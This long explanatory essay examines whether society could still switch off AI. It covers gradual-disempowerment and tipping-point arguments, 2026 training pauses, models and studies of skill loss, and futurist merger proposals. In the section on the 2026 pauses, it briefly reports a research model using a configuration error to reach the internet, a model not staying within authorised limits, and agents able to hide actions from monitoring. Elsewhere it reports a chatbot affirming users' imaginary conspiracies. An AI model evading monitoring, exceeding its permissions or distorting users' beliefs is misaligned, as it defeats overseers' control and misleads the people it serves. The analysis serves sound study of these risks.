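The best-known version of this idea is in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, the 1995 manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski. Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. He argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines would get better results. Eventually, he thought, the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complex for people to make. The machines would then effectively be in control, and people would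 depend on them so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

Ray Kurzweil quoted the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read it there and learned who had written it only when he turned the page. He then quoted it in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in Wired (2000). One of Kaczynski's bombs had seriously injured a friend of Joy's, and Joy condemned the crimes, but he thought the argument deserved an answer. According to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), Joy himself worried most about new technologies that could copy themselves destructively.

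Kaczynski's conclusion holds only if people have to switch everything off at once. How unwilling they are depends on how much they have to give up and how quickly. A city that lost its electricity tonight would be in danger within days, but it could replace all its power stations over twenty years without anybody dying. Similarly, if people could take back 5% of AI's work each year, they could withdraw completely in twenty years. But if they discovered that the AI systems would be able to resist a shutdown in two years, they would have time to take back only 10%. They might also switch off one dangerous system and keep the rest, as OpenAI did in July.

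### Why institutions have needed people

Kaczynski explained why people might keep relying on machines, but not why a society run by machines would stop serving people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people's work and cooperation, so they have had to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. The influence this gives people is easy to overlook because no large institution has ever managed without them.

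People would lose influence over the economy as AI did more of the work. A company that employs 1,000 people has to pay them, and other companies choose what to produce based on what those people buy. If AI replaces them, they spend less, and companies have less reason to make what they want. More of the economy might then consist of companies supplying one another. This could happen even if no AI system had bad intentions and no manager wanted to harm anybody.

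Governments need citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI companies to today's rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so need their citizens' consent less. Such a state could also replace its police with machines that would not refuse to fire on a crowd.

Culture has depended on people because only people could create ideas and pass them on. An idea that ruined everyone who believed it tended to die out with them. AI systems could provide most news, entertainment and even companionship, and could spread ideas among themselves. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, otherwise a critique of the paper, accepts this point, noting that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, but would no longer have to once AI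 made human labour obsolete.

Today people can often use one of these institutions to correct another, such as by voting for laws against a bad employer or striking against a bad government. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could lose influence over all three together. For example, an AI company with few employees might spend some of its profits lobbying for looser rules. A government that gets much of its tax revenue from the company might agree, and the company's chatbots, which many voters use for news and advice, might present the change favourably. The looser rules would let other companies replace more staff with AI, leaving workers with less money and less power to object.

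In this account, most people might want to switch AI off but have no influence over the institutions that could do it, whereas in Kaczynski's account people do not want to switch it off. Both would look like the soft point from outside, because the systems would keep running and nobody able to stop them would try.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that "gradual" only means slower than a sudden takeover, so the process could still take just a few years. The essay calls gradual disempowerment a "Phase 2" problem because people would still face it after they had aligned AI and prevented its most catastrophic misuse.

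### A slope or a tipping point?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts more emphasis on competition. Companies that insist on human decisions fall behind companies that let AI decide. Once AI sets the pace of business, everyone needs more AI to keep up. Armed forces face the same pressure, since a country that removed AI from its military would be at the mercy of countries that hadn't. The paper compares the result to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without enormous harm.

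Competition can make each company unwilling to give up AI long before the industry as a whole is unwilling. Suppose AI lets law firms charge 20% less. A firm that stopped using it would lose clients to cheaper rivals. If the law required every firm to stop, clients would pay more, but no firm would lose business to another. A government could therefore still end the industry's dependence on AI when no firm could afford to stop alone.

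Hendrycks and colleagues describe switching AI off as becoming "more and more prohibitive", which suggests a gradual change. They also call the final state irreversible, but do not say how dependent on AI people would have to be for that to happen.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) explicitly proposes a threshold. It contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. In its example, by 2040 AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack that a healthier society might have survived then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets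 crash, riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh compares such a society to a glass that shatters under rising pressure. She puts the value of the critical threshold outside the scope of her paper and leaves open how anyone could tell it was close. Her scenario illustrates what crossing a threshold would be like, but it isn't evidence that one exists. Her economy also breaks down, whereas Kulveit's and Hendrycks's keep running without serving people. If she is right, switching off AI in a weakened society could itself cause the collapse, which would give people a good reason to refuse.

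All these accounts rely on feedback, meaning that one loss of influence leads to another. Feedback alone does not create a tipping point. Suppose automation directly costs people 10 percentage points of their influence over institutions, and each point lost leads to *g* further points in the next round. The total loss is then

10 + 10*g* + 10*g*² + … = 10 ÷ (1 − *g*)

as long as *g* is below 1.

| Further loss per point (*g*) | Total loss from a 10-point push |
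|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 20 points |
| 0.8 | 50 points |
| 0.9 | 100 points |

If *g* is 1 or more, even a tiny push makes people lose all influence, so *g* = 1 is a tipping point. At *g* = 0.5, the losses double and then stop. The last row shows that people could also lose all influence without passing a tipping point if the push were large enough. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that *g* is above zero and list tipping points among the open research questions, but nobody has measured *g*.

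Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's paper for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised against changes they disliked. In the formula, resistance lowers *g*. If each point lost provokes enough protest to win back 0.4 points, a *g* of 0.9 falls to 0.5, and the total loss falls from 100 points to 20.

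Jedlička also points out that people act on what they believe about a technology. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. He therefore expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could by itself cause abrupt social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity". If so, the largest conflict over AI might come while people still had considerable power over the outcome.

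His criticism of Kasirzadeh is slightly too strong. She does mention citizens who resist surveillance, but in her account governments respond with more surveillance, so resistance increases *g*. Resistance may also stop working, since a strike may barely affect an employer who can replace the strikers with AI. Suppose *g* would be 1.1 without resistance, and strikes and protests reduce it to 0.7. People then lose about 33 points in total from a 10-point push. Once employers can replace the strikers, *g* goes back to 1.1, and the losses continue without any further push.

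This is the best reason to expect a tipping point, because it explains why a society that had coped with automation for years might suddenly stop coping. It depends on how much of people's leverage comes from their work rather than from other sources, such as votes and property.

### Can property, votes or AI advisers protect people?

In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, Matthew Barnett argued that people who were no longer needed for work could still own land, businesses and investments. He thought humanity could live as retired people already do, comfortably and without working, on savings and government welfare. People could also still vote to tax AI companies and share out the proceeds.

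Barnett's comparison works only if somebody enforces the owners' rights. Working people support laws that protect pensions partly because they expect to retire themselves. If everyone retired and AI systems did all the work, there would be no working people left to support those laws. Kulveit and colleagues discuss an argument by Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, that owning capital may not be enough to keep power. An owner who can't understand what AI managers do with a company has trouble telling whether they are working for the owner.

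People can also keep legal power long after they have lost real power. Every act of the British parliament still needs the monarch's consent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. Monarchs have still lived very comfortably, so losing power does not have to mean losing wealth or safety. But they have done so with the continued agreement of the people who took over their power.

Property is little help to people who don't own much. Kaczynski expected that if people kept control of the machines, a small elite would control the large systems and everyone else would control only private machines, such as their own cars. That would not be loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, because somebody would still be in charge, but most people would be no more able to switch off the large systems than if nobody were.

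A more hopeful objection is that aligned AI systems could protect people from disempowerment. An AI adviser could warn its user that a proposed law would reduce voters' power, help thousands of people organise against it, and monitor the people managing their investments. This advice would be better than any people have had before, and it would improve as AI took over their jobs.

However, companies and governments would have AI advisers too, probably better ones. A system that faithfully serves a ministry will help it get what it wants, whether or not that is good for citizens. Advice also can't replace bargaining power. A worker whose job AI can do for a tenth of the price might get good advice on negotiating a raise and still not get one. AI advisers would be most useful while people still had votes that counted and work that employers needed. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still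 intervene during that period, and that we are in it now.

### Attachment and dependence among users

One commenter wanted *Gradual Disempowerment* to include more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. There is still little evidence about how whole societies depend on AI, but there is some about how individual users do.

OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite new protests, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

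Users' attachment delayed the retirement by about six months but did not prevent it. The case is weak evidence about whether people would give up AI, because OpenAI offered those users a newer model in exchange. But it shows that a small minority can care intensely about a particular model. More than 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, so 0.1% is probably hundreds of thousands of people.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that AI was weakening people's judgement. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, checking for any that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements with the chatbot's, or lead the user to act against their own values. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic when the study came out, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual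 Disempowerment*.

| What the classifiers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about software development | below 1% |

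In some of the severe cases, Claude told users that imaginary conspiracies against them were real. In others, users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written, then regretted it immediately. The rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following advice do not always come back to say so.

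In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got more positive ratings than average. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this could be because different people were giving feedback. If companies train their models to win approval, they may unintentionally make this problem worse.

The study also found people who already seemed unable to do without AI. They asked it whether to shower or eat first, and became distressed when they approached their message limits. These people would presumably be very unwilling to switch it off. But the study examined individual conversations, and Sharma and colleagues distinguish what they measured from the more permanent, society-wide loss of influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. About 40% of the conversations were about software development, where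 the measured rates were lowest. Yet a bank that let Claude write and maintain all its software could become completely dependent on AI without any of its conversations counting as disempowering.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies showed in 2026 that they could still stop some of their most valuable work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also delayed its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the stricter security requirements caused significant costs and delays. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

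OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

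These decisions suggest that competition has not yet made stopping impossible. OpenAI slowed down in August even though its rival Meta was speeding up, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Hendrycks and colleagues had dismissed voluntary pauses as unworkable, but they were thinking of a moratorium among rival powers whose armed forces want the most dangerous capabilities. It is much easier for a company to stop for 11 days to repair its security.

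The pauses were also easy because OpenAI stopped only training and some internal use, and kept running the service its customers rely on. No hospital lost its software, and no user lost a companion. So the pauses show that a developer could stop building more capable systems, but not that society could give up the ones it already had.

A company also has to notice a reason to stop. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

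While companies including Anthropic were showing that they could pause, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

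Anthropic's pauses in August show that it is still willing to stop some work without such a promise. But if every developer adopted the same condition, no company in a close race would have to pause, because none would have a significant lead. This would be true even if they all thought their safeguards were inadequate and none of them depended on AI. If they all paused together, none would lose ground to a rival. In September, seven months after his company changed its policy, Amodei called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of AI progress.

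## Can reliance on AI destroy skills past recovery?

Switching off AI systems that a society already uses would be more disruptive than pausing training, which loses a company some progress. People would have to do the systems' work themselves, and they might no longer know how. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) suggests that once people have handed enough decisions to AI, their skills could atrophy until they are less able to decide for themselves. They could still switch the AI off, and might even want to, but they would cope badly without it.

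People have already lost some skills to machines, such as long division and map reading, without much harm. A more worrying claim is that skill loss has a tipping point past which people cannot recover their skills. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), a preprint by three engineers in South Korea, makes this claim with explicit equations, so others can check it.

### Two equations

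The model follows two quantities that range from 0 to 1. *H* is human skill, and 1 means full competence. *D* is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI. The AI's own capability, *K*, uses the same scale as *H* and stays fixed. Skill changes at the rate

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The part before the minus sign is learning, and α sets its speed. People learn only from the tasks they still do, so this part includes (1 − *D*). They learn faster if they already know something, and the factor (*H* + ε) reflects this, where ε is a small number, 0.01, that lets complete beginners start learning. The factor (1 − *H*) slows learning as they approach mastery. The part after the minus sign is forgetting, and β sets its speed. Forgetting increases with how much skill people have and the share of work they hand over.

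Delegation changes at the rate

d*D*/d*t* = *D*(1 − *D*)[γ(*K* − *H*) + δ*D*]

The factor *D*(1 − *D*) keeps delegation between 0 and 1. Inside the square brackets, γ(*K* − *H*) means people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse. The last term, δ*D*, represents social pressure, since people are more likely to delegate when others do.

Suppose γ is 1, δ is 0.5 and people have a skill of 0.9. If *K*, the AI's skill, is 0.8, people's advantage over the AI pushes delegation down by 0.1, while social pressure pushes delegation up by half of *D*, its current level. Delegation therefore grows by itself once it is above 20%. That threshold falls to 10% if *K* rises to 0.85, and at *K* = 0.9 any amount of delegation grows.

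More delegation means less practice, which lowers skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison. In the picture of the ball and the valleys, one valley is full skill with no delegation, and the other is no skill with full delegation. The ridge between them is a line across combinations of skill and delegation, so a highly skilled group can delegate more than a less skilled one before it tips into the no-skill valley. As *K* rises, the ridge moves towards the skilled valley, and that valley disappears when *K* reaches 1.

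Full dependence on AI remains stable however weak the AI becomes, which is an extreme case of hysteresis. Once people have no skill and delegate everything, replacing the AI with a worse one does not lead them to regain the skill. They regain it only if somebody rations the AI or takes it away.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) presents a separate model with a similar boundary, which remains under several changes to the assumptions, including letting people learn from the AI. The agreement between the two models is only modest support for the boundary, because both assume that good short-term results lead people to practise less. The second paper describes its model as stylised and does not claim to have calibrated it.

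### Where the threshold of 0.85 comes from

In the equations, the skilled state remains stable at every *K* below 1. Park and colleagues got their threshold of about 0.85 from simulations of 100 people following the equations for 200 steps, with random disturbances. When *K* is below 0.80, average skill stays above 0.80. Average skill ends at 0.59 when *K* is 0.85, 0.16 when *K* is 0.90 and 0.05 when *K* is 0.95. The disturbances can push people out of the skilled state well before *K* reaches 1.

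The threshold also depends on how skilled people are at the start and how much they delegate. In these simulations they begin with an average skill of 0.8 and delegate 10% of their work, so when *K* is 0.85 the average person is already worse than the AI and delegation grows from the first step. In another simulation, people start with a skill of 0.95 and delegate 2%, and they stay close to full skill at every *K* below 1. The same AI could therefore destroy skills in one profession but not in a more expert one. Park and colleagues report that the threshold stays between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they change the model's other settings, but they do not vary the starting point in those tests.

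One of those settings is scope, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, which they put at 70%. It does not appear in the two equations as printed, but it explains why they think calculators are safe. A calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic, but arithmetic is a tiny part of what people think about. They also tested the objection that people would use the time AI frees to improve at something else. In a version with two skills, doing so slightly raised total skill while AI could do only one of them, but both skills collapsed when AI could do both.

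To compare real systems with the threshold, Park and colleagues divided each model's score on four tests (general knowledge, programming, medicine and law) by an expert human's score and averaged the results. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 in April 2025. If this is the right measure, the world passed the threshold more than three years ago.

No general collapse of professional skill has followed, but that does not refute the model, because skill takes time to decay. Park and colleagues also treat these values as upper bounds, since an AI model may do better on a test than at work. However, they never say how long one step of the simulation lasts. Without that, there is no date by which the collapse should be visible, so its absence so far is not evidence for or against the model.

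### How irreversible is the loss?

Park and colleagues say that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their first equation doesn't support this. If people give up AI completely, *D* is 0 and there is no forgetting, so the time needed to get from no skill to half skill is

ln[(0.5 + ε) ÷ 0.5ε] ÷ [α(1 + ε)]

With ε = 0.01, this is about 4.6 ÷ α. The paper's supplement uses α = 0.05, which gives about 92 time units, but the recovery time stated there is about 2,000.

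The 2,000 is the paper's timescale, 1 ÷ (αε), which equals 100 ÷ α. People would take that long to reach *full* skill if they kept learning at a beginner's pace, but they speed up as soon as they know anything. At a skill of 0.1, they learn about ten times as fast as at zero. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues give a recovery time of 77.8 units, less than a twenty-fifth of 2,000. The shorter time is almost exactly what the equation gives for people who start with 1% of full skill.

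In this model, relearning takes only slightly longer than forgetting. At the paper's standard forgetting rate, β = 0.03, people who delegate everything fall from full skill to 1% in about 154 time units. If they then stop using AI, they get back to 99% in about 168. So if the loss took ten years, the recovery would take about eleven.

The claim doesn't hold at slower rates either. Park and colleagues' fit to school results gives α = 0.013 and β = 0.004. If those are yearly rates, recovery from nothing to half skill would take about 350 years, but people would lose only 4% of their skill after a decade of complete delegation.

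A weaker kind of irreversibility remains, because people in the dependent state have no reason to leave it while a capable AI is available. Unless they stayed off AI long enough to become better than it, they would slide back when it returned. If *K* is 0.85 and γ and δ are both 0.5, people who start with 1% of full skill would need about 115 time units without AI before they could safely delegate 2% of their work again. This looks more like Alfour's soft point of no return than an inability to learn.

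Recovery would be impossible only if ε were exactly zero, meaning there were no teachers, books or records left to learn from. Making ε a hundred times smaller only doubles the recovery time, to about 184 units. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and started again in 2015, because satellite navigation had come to seem vulnerable to attack. The Academy had not used the skill much for years, but it still existed elsewhere.

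Yet a skill that takes a few years to recover is no help in an emergency. If a hospital's doctors can't diagnose patients without AI, the hospital can't safely switch the AI off at short notice, even if the doctors could eventually retrain.

### What Park and colleagues fitted the model to

To set the forgetting rate, Park and colleagues took one measurement of skill loss from each of four fields and calculated

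β = −ln(1 − loss) ÷ time

| Field | Loss used | Period | β | What the loss figure is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | Exam results compared with students who had no AI |
| Colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week | Fall in a detection rate after AI arrived |
| Satellite navigation | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month | An estimate based on a correlation |
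| Flying | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month | Share of pilots who failed a task |

One unknown number can always be set to match one measurement exactly, so the fit doesn't test whether the model is right. Park and colleagues acknowledge this. The formula also describes plain exponential decay without learning or feedback, so it would give the same four rates even if there were no tipping point.

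Their largest test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Here they measured delegation by internet adoption, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, so the data contain almost nothing about AI. Because they took delegation from records, they also tested only the first equation, but the tipping point depends on the second.

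They report that the model beats simpler ones because it needs only three parameters for all 15 countries, while the alternatives need 16 or 30. But it must also start each country from its own score, and they don't count those 15 starting values as parameters. Their model has a Bayesian information criterion of 521, compared with 547 and 541 for the alternatives (lower is better). Counting the starting values would raise theirs to about 590, the worst of the three.

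The model's main limitation, which Park and colleagues acknowledge, is that the evidence supports its decay rates but not its tipping point. They call the tipping point a hypothesis until long-term studies test it. A sudden drop in skill as AI improves would support it, as would a failure to recover after people lose access. The model also holds AI capability fixed and ignores inequality and social networks. Its pure equation form exaggerates the loss compared with the simulations.

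### Students

The school figure comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, for which Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly 1,000 high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, this was a randomised trial at a Turkish school in autumn 2023, with about fifty classes and four 90-minute sessions. During practice, students using a version much like ordinary ChatGPT got grades 48% higher than students without AI, and students using a tutor designed to protect learning got grades 127% higher.

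After the AI was removed, the first group scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. The 17% therefore measures how much less they learned than their classmates, but Park and colleagues entered it as a rate of forgetting. They also describe the students with the tutor as having "recovered fully", although the tutor had largely avoided the harm and these students had not lost much.

In a newer study, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested 1,222 adults on skills they had mostly learned long ago, with two experiments on fractions and one on reading. In the larger fractions experiment, half the participants could ask GPT-5 for help with 11 problems. Everybody then did three problems alone. Those who had been offered AI solved 71% of them, and the others 77%.

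How people used the AI seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. The groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand. But people chose how to use the AI, so the comparison does not prove that asking for answers caused the difference.

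Adults don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. The people who had asked for answers also skipped more problems, so at least part of the effect looks like lower effort, and the others had just had more practice. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar gap with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though weaker solvers may have asked more often. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews such trials and one on programmers learning an unfamiliar software library, and concludes that they do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss.

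### Doctors and pilots

Evidence about experts matters more for control, because experts would have to take over from AI. The best-known study of them, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres where AI had begun to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI in the three months after.

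The fall remained after adjustment for other measured factors, but this was not a randomised trial, so different patients or a change over time could explain some of it. An outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) cautioned against attributing the fall to AI alone. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill after using AI.

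A more recent Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
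| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' results were about the same after AI as before it. The experienced doctors' results make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using AI completely in the last phase, while the Polish centres were using it routinely. The Norwegian average could hide a short dip that disappeared with practice. If so, both studies could be right, and the lost skill would have come back within months.

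For pilots, Park and colleagues cite *Thoughts in Flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014), a study of what 18 airline pilots thought about while flying a simulator. The 38% figure seems to come from a companion study, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014). In that study, 6 of 16 Boeing 747 pilots navigating without the flight computer failed to fly the published heading after an abandoned landing.

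Error rates for the other navigation tasks ranged from zero to 44%. If Park and colleagues had chosen a task that only one pilot failed, their forgetting rate would have been about seven times lower. Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the study cannot show how much skill they had lost.

It does show that some skills last better than others. The pilots could still handle the controls and read the instruments well, although only two of them ever practised with all the automation off. They were much worse at keeping track of where they were and what came next, the skills that somebody supervising an AI system would need most. Only one pilot got through the whole navigation exercise without a serious error, and pilots whose minds wandered more made more mistakes.

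### Working without AI on purpose

If practice preserves skill, the obvious remedy is to make people work without AI some of the time. Park and colleagues simulated this for an AI with *K* = 0.9.

| Share of work that people must do without AI | Skill at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

They recommend 20%, or one day a week, which preserves 92% more skill than doing nothing. Because doing nothing preserves so little, skill still only reaches 0.305, well below the 0.5 they treat as resilient. Only the 40% rule gets above that level. Random AI failures also help by forcing people to practise. Making the AI unavailable a quarter of the time raises skill from 0.127 to 0.346.

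The amount of practice needed depends heavily on how fast people forget. If delegation stays fixed at *D*, skill in the first equation settles (ignoring ε) at

1 − (β ÷ α) × *D* ÷ (1 − *D*)

or at zero if this is negative. With the paper's standard rates, people have to do about 55% of the work themselves to keep half their skill. (The simulations require less, presumably because they assume that AI can do only 70% of tasks.) If people forgot ten times more slowly, 11% would be enough. So one rule for every profession makes little sense. A pilot may need only occasional practice at handling the controls but frequent practice at navigation.

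The practice also has to be the right kind. The US aviation regulator already recommends that airline pilots fly by hand more often, but that would do little for their navigation skills. In the 747 study, pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled the simulated failures no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures. A monthly drill in which the AI goes down at a known time and in a known way might have the same weakness.

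Park and colleagues estimate that a weekly day without AI reduces that day's output by about 20%, or the week's by 4%. The loss could be much larger. If AI makes staff four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated for themselves, working without it one day in five would reduce the week's output by 15%. A company might accept this loss only if a regulator also required its rivals to work one day a week without AI.

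Another option is to keep a few people fully skilled. The model tracks average skill, but an average of 0.1 could mean that everybody remembers a tenth of the job or that a tenth of people can do all of it. Only people who can do the whole job could run a hospital for a week or train the others. If a tenth of the staff always worked without AI while the rest were four times as productive with it, total output would fall by 7.5%, half the loss from the weekly day without AI.

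But practice can preserve only skills that people once had. If an AI system designs drugs by methods no chemist has ever understood, working without it one day a week will keep chemists good at the old methods. They could then continue designing drugs if the system were switched off, but the practice would not help them judge whether to switch it off.

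## What do futurists mean by merging with AI, and how near is it?

Some futurists think people should merge with AI to raise their own abilities, not just preserve old skills. Their proposals range from replacing the brain with a computer to becoming close friends with a chatbot.

### Replacing the brain or amplifying it

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the most drastic version of merging in *Mind Children* (1988). A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who is awake, scans the top few millimetres of the brain and writes a program that imitates them. The patient can press a button to let the program briefly stand in for that layer. Once the patient is satisfied that it makes no difference, the surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the layer and starts on the next. At the end the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer, and the surgeon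 disconnects the old body, which dies.

Moravec's procedure would take a patient from fully human to fully artificial without the patient ever noticing a change. He wanted people to share the advantages he expected machines to have. A mind on a computer could think faster, make copies of itself and exchange memories with other minds. But the procedure joins a person to a computer rather than to an AI system, so human minds and AI systems would still be separate afterwards, though both would run as software.

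In "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. An AI system might become superhuman by itself, or people might work so closely with computers that the combination counted as superhuman, which Vinge called intelligence amplification. He thought this second route could be easier, because it builds on minds that already work. He wrote that somebody with a doctorate and a good computer could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

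Vinge suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Organisers later tried this, and for some years the best teams beat chess programs playing alone. Amplification made people much better at chess, but as the programs improved, people fell behind and had less and less to add to their teams.

### Kurzweil's timetable

Ray Kurzweil set out the best-known timetable in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and kept its two main dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024):

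- By 2029, AI reaches human level.
- During the 2030s, microscopic robots called nanobots enter the brain through its smallest blood vessels. They connect the neocortex, the outer layer that handles language and abstract thought, to computers in the cloud.
- By 2045, people have merged with AI and expanded their intelligence a millionfold. Kurzweil calls this the Singularity.

Kurzweil writes in an article that the merger will lead to a world with "no distinction between the biological and the mechanical". In his 2005 book, he makes the same claim about humans and machines, but also describes that world as still human. He seems to mean that a single mind would run partly on neurons and partly on computers, and that the line between the two parts would no longer matter. This goes further than machines that pass for people.

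Kurzweil calls this an expansion of humanity because he doesn't define people by their biology. He told an audience in September that the point of humans is to "expand who we are" (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). He thinks of a person as a pattern that changes over time, so the material it runs on isn't essential. He also expects AI to grow up inside human society and reflect its values. On this view, people can't lose control to AI, because the AI is part of them.

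Kurzweil's argument depends on counting the artificial part as part of the person. If someone's intelligence grows a millionfold while their neurons stay the same, the neurons supply a millionth of the total. Kurzweil would say the person has grown, but a sceptic could call the result an AI system with a small human component. Kurzweil's forecast includes no test for choosing between the two descriptions.

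Kurzweil's date for human-level AI looks much more plausible than it did in 2005. According to Russell, almost all the heads of the leading AI companies now expect AGI between 2027 and 2030. Kurzweil's dates for brain technology look much worse, because he expected nanobots to scan brains from the inside during the 2020s and nobody has come close to doing that.

The most similar project may be at Subsense, a Palo Alto company that Kurzweil now advises. Oreskovic reports that it wants to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose. Magnetic coils in a cap would then use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. Subsense is still experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed in September was a non-working mock-up. If AI keeps to Kurzweil's timetable but the brain link does not, AI systems will overtake people who are still using keyboards and screens.

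### Why Altman and Musk want a merger

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a different reason for merging in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. If two species both want to be dominant, he argued, they will come into conflict, so people should want "one team" whose members all care about each other. He called a merger "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he guessed, humans would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. (A bootloader is a small program that starts up a computer.)

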